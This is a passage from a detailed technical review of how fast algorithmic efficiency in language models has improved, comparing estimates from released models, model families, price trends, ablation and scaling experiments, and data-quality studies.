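The rate differed for other targets. The compute needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger classifier than AlexNet, halved every 17 months. In English-to-French translation, the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a halving every six months. Hernandez and Brown had few data points outside image recognition and left open whether the trend would hold for other AI tasks. Later estimates for language models, including one by Ho and colleagues, use the published results of many models instead.

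All of these comparisons need a fixed task with a clear measure of success. Users also want programs that are general and easy to maintain, which these benchmarks don't measure. Results beyond the fixed target don't count either. VGG-11, a 2014 classifier, reached a higher final accuracy than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's level, so by this measure it was worse.

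## Efficiency estimates from released models

Hernandez and Brown retrained old image classifiers to measure progress, but this is rarely practical for large language models because training one costs too much and companies publish few details. Researchers can instead estimate the pace of progress from released models if they know each model's training compute, performance and release date.

One method is to choose a fixed score, find the least compute any model had used to reach it by each date, and measure how fast this minimum falls. This needs few assumptions, but often only a handful of models set the minimum for a given score. The alternative is to fit a scaling law with an added time term to all the models at once. This uses far more data, but the estimate depends on how accurate the formula is.

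### A scaling law with a time term

Ho and colleagues fitted such a formula to language models from 2012 to 2023. They gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, and about 231 of these came with enough information to use. Training compute varied by more than eight orders of magnitude. The measure of performance was how well a model predicted the next token in standard text collections, two of Wikipedia articles and the older Penn Treebank. The formula adapts the scaling law from the Chinchilla paper:

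L = A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. A model from year t performs as though it had e^(at) times as many parameters and e^(bt) times as many training tokens as it has. Since compute is proportional to N × D, efficiency grows at the combined rate a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. For example, at a combined rate of 1, efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year and the halving time is 8.3 months. The formula omits the floor E because it could not be estimated precisely from the data, and including it made little difference to the halving time.

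The preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). Ho and colleagues also compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. These figures come from the original 2024 version of the paper. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) rounds the central estimate to 3-fold a year and gives an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Ho and colleagues calculated this interval later from updated data, and it is the better guide to the uncertainty.

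Ho and colleagues extrapolate the pooled estimate to calculate that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. This total is very sensitive to the halving time. If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, the gain over nine years is only 7,400-fold, and the two ends of the original interval give gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Such a gain would be hard to observe, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to match a modern one. The extrapolation also assumes that innovations help equally at every scale, which later training experiments contradict.

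Over the same period, physical training compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms for 42%. Ho and colleagues also applied the Shapley decomposition to the improvement in the models' predictions. In the results below, "compute" combines the effects of larger models and larger datasets:

| Earlier model | Later model | Compute | Algorithms |
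|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | Transformer, 2018 | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Compute's share was roughly 60–95% across all the pairs they tested. It rose over time, most likely because developers began to increase compute faster. There is no clear sign that algorithmic progress slowed after the transformer arrived. Erdil and Besiroglu used a similar method for image recognition and found a larger share for algorithms, 25–70%.

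The formula measures software progress as a whole, because it cannot distinguish better training data from better use of the same data. Developers also tended to introduce new methods and larger models together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The formula cannot date a breakthrough either, since it spreads progress evenly over time, so Ho and colleagues had to add a separate term to measure the transformer's contribution. They estimate a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 at the scale of 2024's frontier models, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. This is about a fifth of the total gain from algorithms on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of average progress. When they excluded transformers and refitted the formula, the interval widened enough to include zero progress. Versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time predicted the data almost as well as the preferred one,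 so these data can't show whether new methods shifted the scaling curve or made it steeper.

### The least compute that reaches a score

The fixed-score method avoids these assumptions, but its results depend heavily on the chosen score. For Erdil and Besiroglu's image classifiers, the halving time ranged from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to three weeks at 88%.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the method to language models released between 2023 and 2025. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through these records. At the median level, the compute required fell 16-fold a year. Scher also averaged the rates for all levels on a logarithmic scale, giving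 more weight to levels with more records, and got 57-fold a year.

At individual levels, the compute needed fell 9-fold a year for a score of 20, 210-fold for 25, and 30,000-fold for 45. The line for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute. The gap came from a difference in efficiency between the two companies, not a breakthrough made that week, but the method counts it as progress over time. In a more extreme case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, which would be a 244-million-fold improvement if it continued for a year.

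A critic argued that the headline result came mainly from Grok 3 and another high-compute model, Llama 3.1-405B. Scher removed both, which lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew that claim but still considered the method unreliable. Even so, the two made similar predictions for the year from September 2025. The critic expected the compute needed for a score of 65 to fall about 13-fold, and Scher expected 20-fold.

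Scher describes these results as catch-up progress, meaning how fast developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. This can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know the goal is reachable and can distil a larger model into a smaller one. For example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the earlier model BERT with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Scher argues that such cases belong in a measure of catch-up because older models are usually available to help train newer ones.

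### Using model families to measure the effect of compute

Researchers can also estimate software progress as the rise in capability that extra compute does not explain. They isolate the effect of compute by comparing models within a family, which one developer trains at different sizes with the same methods.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with a capability score that combines results from 38 benchmarks. A single benchmark is useful only until models approach full marks, whereas the combined scale can follow progress for longer. The paper assumes that

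capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b represents the quality of the software. Within a family b stays fixed, so comparing the models gives k, which averaged 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. An increase in compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, would have had the same effect, so software progress was about 6-fold a year.

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The estimate uses just 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama family. Llama 2 alone implies 4-fold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, and the paper has no explanation for the difference. With statistical error included, the results range from 1-fold to 50-fold. The paper also includes estimates from the fixed-score method, which range from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

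Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The research organisation METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, effective compute must have grown nearly 14-fold a year to produce the observed trend. Training compute grew roughly 4-fold a year, which leaves about 3.5-fold a year for software, with a 95% interval of 2-fold to 37-fold.

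| Source | Central estimate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%, recalculated) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across three families) |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI, overall judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Epoch AI's judgement covers all training, including the later stages that most studies miss. It is based partly on comparisons between individual models. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on a test of general knowledge, which implies progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

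Different approaches all suggest rapid progress, and Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the approaches share data. Scher relies on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, as do Whitfill and colleagues, and Llama 3.1 appears in both studies that use model families. Progress of several-fold a year is well supported, but the evidence is too weak to distinguish 3-fold from 10-fold.

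### When better developers use more or less compute

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues' formula treats all developers in a given year as equally efficient. If more efficient developers tend to use more or less compute than others, the formula misjudges how much compute helps, and more data alone would not solve this problem.

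In a hypothetical example, two labs' scores rise by one point each time effective compute doubles. Between the first and second years, both labs quadruple their compute and double their efficiency.

| | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, year 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| Lab B, year 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Lab A, year 2 | 64 | 2 | 128 | 7 |
| Lab B, year 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 6 |

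An analyst sees only the compute and the scores. In each year, Lab A has four times as much compute as Lab B and scores one point higher, so doubling compute seems to add half a point. Between the years, each lab's compute grows fourfold and its score rises by three points. The analyst credits one point to compute and the other two to software. At half a point per doubling, two points correspond to four doublings, so software efficiency appears to have grown 16-fold when it actually doubled.

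Suppose instead that Lab A, which has more compute, is also more efficient. The first-year scores become 5 and 2, and the second-year scores 8 and 5. Doubling compute then seems to add one and a half points, which is enough to explain each lab's three-point gain, so the analyst concludes that there was no software progress.

Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company with better algorithms may need less data to stay ahead. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study. When true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% if larger datasets went with better algorithms and 93% if they went with worse ones. The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, which nobody has measured.

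One comparison suggests that the published rate is too high. The exponent β, which describes how quickly error falls as data grows, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. If this bias were the only reason for the gap, they would have overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, and the compute requirement would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

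The studies of model families are a partial check, because they measure the effect of compute among models that share algorithms. They still find progress of 3.5-fold and 6-fold a year, which makes a ninefold overstatement unlikely, though they cover few families and use different measures of capability. Whitfill suggests a more direct solution: experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random.

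### Why the estimates barely cover post-training

Post-training is the training that follows a model's main training run, such as teaching the model to follow instructions and rewarding it for solving problems. Companies have published too little about how much compute it takes for researchers to establish a trend. Ho and colleagues leave post-training out. The later studies use benchmark scores that reflect post-training, but their compute figures mostly cover only the main run, so any improvement from extra post-training compute looks like better software.

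Scher estimates that post-training compute was less than 10% of the main run's for most models in the data, though Grok 4 used much more. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also use more compute per answer, which training figures don't include.

The few available figures for post-training are rough. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models achieved about a 10-fold gain on mathematics and science benchmarks. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training progress at 3-fold a year, without explaining its reasoning.

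This is a serious gap, because reasoning models set every new capability record in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* after October 2024. A forecast from the trend up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. The paper later found that the rate of progress had nearly doubled around April 2024, several months before reasoning models became common. But in simulated data with no acceleration, the same test falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Even with hindsight, capability scores give only a rough date for one of the most important recent changes in method.

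### How much of frontier progress comes from compute

The yearly rates don't show how much of the improvement in the best models came from software. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, address this with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of performance is MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, with scores adjusted for guessing. They fit a regression of this form:

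ln(score/(1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which has no upper limit, unlike the score itself. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures a company's own methods and data, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model. Dividing a term by 0.79 converts it to powers of ten of compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods added 0.69, equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

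Efficiency also varies widely between models. Microsoft's models performed as well as small developers' models that used about 60 times as much compute. Even within a single company, after adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. Specialisation and fine-tuning probably explain part of this spread. The variation makes it risky to infer an industry trend from a few models.

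Meta's Llama 2 70B scored best in the first period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored best in the last. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80–90% at the frontier. These shares depend on the baseline from which compute counts as a contribution, so the change between the two models is a clearer measure. Compute grew about 5,000-fold and shared progress 7.5-fold, so compute supplied 81% of their combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

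The 5,000-fold increase is much larger than the industry-wide growth in frontier compute. Llama 2 70B trailed GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released. The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is eight times the largest estimate in Epoch AI's data, which is for Grok 4. For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues had to use unofficial estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. Leaving out these estimates did not change their conclusion that compute was the main source of frontier gains.

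If frontier compute grew 5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it rose only about 13-fold over those 19 months. With 7.5-fold shared progress, compute would then account for about 56% of the growth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also suggests a more even division. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and software alone would have raised it by about 0.3 (range 0.1 to 0.5). Mertens and colleagues exclude ten reasoning models, and including them makes frontier progress less dependent on compute. Compute was probably the larger contributor over the past decade, but a compute share of 80–90% is likely too high for recent frontier progress.

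### Why the answer changes for existing capabilities

Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest models that could reach a modest score of 15%. Among major developers, the training compute needed fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. The regression divides the changes in log-odds as follows, with small differences due to rounding:

| Contribution | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
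|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model-specific effects | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared progress contributes the same 0.7 in both columns. At the frontier, developers combined it with far more compute, so it accounted for less than half of the improvement. For the smaller models, they used it to reduce compute while keeping performance about the same. Software has to explain all of that reduction when the score is fixed, because using less compute can only lower the score. Compute can therefore drive most of the progress at the frontier even when software drives most of the decline in the compute needed to match existing capabilities.

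Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of a particular score can fall much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe an OpenAI model that could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 750 times less. Earlier data from Epoch AI showed prices falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score.

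Some of this fall comes from cheaper computing, not algorithmic progress. At the recent 49% yearly improvement in price-performance, hardware accounts for about 16% of a 13-fold price fall on a logarithmic scale, leaving a little under 9-fold. Competition can also lower prices by reducing profit margins, without any technical improvement. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes that these price cuts must end once prices approach costs, while technical progress can continue. It therefore uses the lowest price on offer for open models, which any company can run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After restricting the data to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it attributed about 3-fold a year to algorithms.

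A developer can also lower the price by training a smaller model on more text. The smaller model costs less to run but may take more compute to train, so a lower price does not always mean more efficient training.

Benchmarks can distort price trends too, if test questions have leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to the test. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) presents a price index that adjusts for model quality. Removing benchmarks with signs of leaked questions barely affected the ranking of models but changed the estimated yearly price trend by a factor of about 1.6. The index fell only about 2-fold a year over 2025 and 2026, much less than Roodman's 13-fold. One likely reason is that Zhu tracks prices across the market, whereas Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach each score. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because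 reasoning models used more tokens, which offset the lower price per token.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive requires an estimate of how fast new software reduces the training compute needed for capabilities that no model yet has. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, a millionfold gap in effective compute would take 5.3 years to close at Ho and colleagues' original rate of 2.7-fold a year, but 3.3 years if the forecaster used the 13-fold annual fall in prices instead.

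## Training experiments that isolate single innovations

Statistics on released models show roughly how fast efficiency has improved, but not which innovations improved it. Researchers can identify these innovations by training models that differ in only one respect. In an ablation, they replace one component of a modern model with its older equivalent, retrain the model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. In a scaling experiment, they repeat the comparison at several model sizes to see whether the gain changes with compute.

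In a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gundlach and colleagues used both methods to try to explain the roughly 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from released models.

### Small gains from single components

The ablations started from a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. After each change, Gundlach and colleagues retuned the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the parameters. They then recorded the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

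| Component | Older and newer version | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling numbers between layers) | after each layer → before each layer | 1.87 |
| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) | SGD → AdamW | 1.67 |
| Positional encoding (how the model represents word order) | sinusoidal → rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function (the non-linear step in each layer) | GeLU → SwiGLU | 1.17 |
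| Learning-rate schedule | several common schedules | less than 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency, and the changes together achieved less than the gains in the table would imply if multiplied. Multiplying all the single gains, including the gain from replacing an LSTM with an early transformer, predicts that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes made since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because these measurements come from fitted lines, and individual training curves give 5.9 instead of 7.9 and 2.7 instead of 1.33.

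Removing one component from a modern model can hurt performance more than lacking that component did in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues compare such an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits. Multiplying published gains together is therefore likely to overstate total progress.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows with compute

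An LSTM processes text in order and compresses it into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can access every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of model, with up to 29 million parameters, on the same web text and fitted a scaling law to each. They put the lowest achievable loss at 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

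The gap widens because the transformer's scaling law is steeper. Suppose that error above the floor falls as a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one, with β greater than α. The compute-equivalent gain then follows in four steps:

1. With compute C, the old method has an error of a·C^(−α).
2. The new method reaches the same error with compute C′, where b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α).
3. Solving for C′ gives C′ = (b/a)^(1/β)·C^(α/β).
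4. The gain is C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β)·C^(1−α/β).

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain grows with C for as long as both scaling laws hold.

The fitted exponents were α = 0.067 for the LSTM and β = 0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style components. The gain therefore grows as C^0.25, or about 1.8-fold for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, C. Historical records instead give the transformer's compute, C′. In terms of C′, the exponent is β/α − 1, or 0.33, so the gain grows about 2.1-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. Adding the modern components raised the transformer's exponent only slightly, to 0.093, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gains from those components as independent of scale.

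Developers also gained from correcting how they divided compute between model size and training data. The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues implied that most extra compute (C) should go to a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens only as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues later used Chinchilla to show that the two should grow about equally. The two recipes give similar results at the scales that Kaplan and colleagues studied but diverge at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that gives a gain from switching of about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and 18× at 10²⁴. These figures assume that developers had followed the older recipe, which nobody can confirm for many models.

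Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, the gains over an LSTM are:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the older scaling recipe | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes treated as independent of scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain equals 2.1-fold progress a year since 2012 and is smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5.

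The first version of the study had higher figures, which people still quote widely. In the conference abstract, Gundlach and colleagues give a total of 6,930 for 2023, about twice the revised total. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, announced that the two scale-dependent changes supplied 91% of the gains, but that figure is for 2025 and a larger amount of compute.

### The rate of progress depends on the baseline

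*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, gives a hypothetical example of the effect of scale dependence, in which developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and found no new algorithms until 2025, but kept training larger models. If the transformer's advantage grew tenfold with scale over those years, a study that compared each year's models with LSTMs would report a further tenfold of algorithmic progress, even though nobody had improved an algorithm in that time.

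Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, which with the exponents implies a historical rate of about 1.6-fold a year for this effect (4.1^0.33). They also calculate that the advantage of recent transformers over LSTMs grew 63% a year. These transformers use a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only some parts of the network for each token. Their advantage over dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, is a constant twofold, so that comparison shows no yearly progress.

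If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the 63% would fall to about 15%. A developer with a small, fixed compute budget misses most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became only about 20 times as efficient at 10¹⁶ FLOP over the whole period, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison using the first version's figures. The gain between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400-fold with the historical growth in compute, but would have been 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly all of it from the switch to transformers.

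A forecaster who overlooks the baseline can count the same gain twice. Suppose AGI built with today's methods would need a million times the compute of today's best transformer. That estimate already includes the transformer's steeper slope. If compute grows 5-fold and efficiency 2.7-fold a year, the gap closes in 5.3 years. But if the transformer's growing lead over LSTMs accounts for a factor of 1.6 in that 2.7, new methods contribute only a factor of 1.7 a year, and the gap takes about 6.5 years to close.

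### Some gains grow with scale and others shrink

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-independent advances, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent advances, which help substantially only at large scale and can even hurt performance at small scale. It classifies the transformer and mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent and estimates, from published results, gains of 20-fold to 50-fold for the transformer and 7-fold to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts. The upper figure for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which differ in many other ways.

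They also trained small GPT-2-style models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. Multi-query attention and sparse attention are variants of attention, the mechanism through which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens, that use fewer computing resources. FlashAttention computes standard attention while moving less data inside the chip.

| Innovation | Classification | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
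|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positional encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The three compute-independent advances combined almost as well as multiplication predicts, so the large shortfall in the other ablations does not always occur. However, their joint gain roughly halved, from 3.65 to 1.92, when the model doubled in size, which fits poorly with the label "compute-independent". The gains from the two compute-dependent advances changed in the expected direction, but neither advance beat the baseline. The table also appears to contain an error, because sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model (3.42 against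 3.54), which should mean a gain above 1 by Sanderson and colleagues' own definition. Two nearby model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested mixture-of-experts in much larger experiments. It trained over 300 models and found that the advantage over dense models grows with compute as a power law. For a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, it predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at 10²² FLOP. The team then trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense one with about a seventh of the compute. These results contradict the constant twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier literature. Forethought concludes that scale-dependent changes may be even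 more important than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. The results also mean that there was some progress measured against dense transformers, although the measured rate still depends on the baseline.

Other innovations save less compute as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. AdamW needed 1.4 times as much compute as the fastest optimiser at the smallest size, but only 1.1 times as much at the largest. Developers of new optimisers had claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times, partly because they compared their optimisers with a poorly tuned AdamW.

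Some differences can only be measured in expensive training runs. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested Canon layers, a small addition that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. In earlier experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, random variation between runs hid the layers' benefit. With 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the layers saved about 30% of the training tokens, an efficiency gain of about 1.4 times. Each run of that size cost roughly $100,000, so few academic groups can afford such tests.

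### How much rests on extrapolation

None of the runs by Gundlach and colleagues used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend the fitted lines by at least four orders of magnitude. The fits imply that an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten million times the compute of any run, to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and points out that scale dependence might change with scale.

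Extrapolating this far greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction. If the fitted curve stays fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they have data, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. If only the exponent changes, the gain ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but this test also changes the predictions at scales where they measured the loss. The formal error in each exponent is at most 0.001, far smaller than the variation they tested, but it does not account for mistakes in tuning.

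Poor tuning is a particular concern for the LSTM because few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs. Experts believed that the older optimiser SGD was unsuitable for transformers until someone found settings that nearly closed the gap with newer optimisers. Better settings might also exist for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues did check that a single-layer LSTM beats a two-layer one at every size they tested, and their transformer exponent agrees with another group's. Their experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, so they could not measure the benefit of methods for handling long texts.

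The steep gap is also specific to the LSTM of the 2010s rather than common to all networks that read text in order. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, with dense transformers in 672 training runs, with budgets from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every budget. If researchers had invented it in 2017, the transformer might have brought no gain in training efficiency. However, networks with equal loss can still differ in ability. Allen-Zhu tested other networks that, like xLSTM, avoid the transformer's attention mechanism. They matched transformers on standard benchmarks but could not reliably retrieve a fact from 500 tokens of text.

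Statistical evidence also points to a smaller gain. Ho and colleagues' data on released models give an estimate of a 7.2-fold gain from the transformer at 2024's frontier scale, with an upper bound of only 46-fold.

The total of 3,360 is therefore a rough scenario, and the 88% share depends on the same extrapolation and on the outdated figure for mixture-of-experts. The direct measurement is much stronger evidence. Over a roughly 30-fold increase in the transformer's compute, its advantage over the LSTM more than tripled. Earlier experiments on speech had also found a steeper scaling law for transformers. The study's two main conclusions are that much of the apparent algorithmic gain needed scale and that the measured rate depends on the baseline. Fogelson, a co-author, argues that both hold even if the exponents differ only modestly. The derivation supports this, since any lasting difference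 in slope makes the gain depend on compute.

### The case that data matters more

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text and measured how well the models predicted more of that text, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. Based on other researchers' work, they estimate that better data contributed at most a factor of about 3, but they consider this highly uncertain and leave it out of their total. One newer dataset, DCLM, reportedly gave a 10-fold gain.

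Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to a larger dataset that matches the tested skills much more closely, with large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Microsoft's Phi models improved similarly at a fixed size and compute budget. AI companies also pay heavily for data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to write and label examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion. This spending doesn't show how much the data improved efficiency, and Millidge admits that the argument is based on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence.

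As a direct test, Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because loss is not comparable between datasets, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

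These two gains would multiply to 44-fold, but Patel and Han report that changing both together gives a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If each single gain is measured from the 2019 combination, data accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain in the Shapley decomposition and model recipes account for 28%.

The result depends on the choice of test. The benchmarks mostly consist of English multiple-choice questions, and the 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, was filtered by a classifier trained to pick out text that improves a model's performance. The Pile, a varied collection of scientific papers, legal opinions, computer code and other text, did worse than the 2019 dataset. They might have ranked differently on a programming test. Patel and Han also tuned the training settings only to a limited extent, which makes the gains from newer recipes especially uncertain.

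They suspect that data quality matters less for larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text without losing much. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) provides some support. Mohri and colleagues compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with five filtered versions. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on it, after many passes through the data. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, however, they estimate that this reversal would require around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute used for Grok 4. Filtering probably still helps at today's scale, even if its advantage is shrinking.

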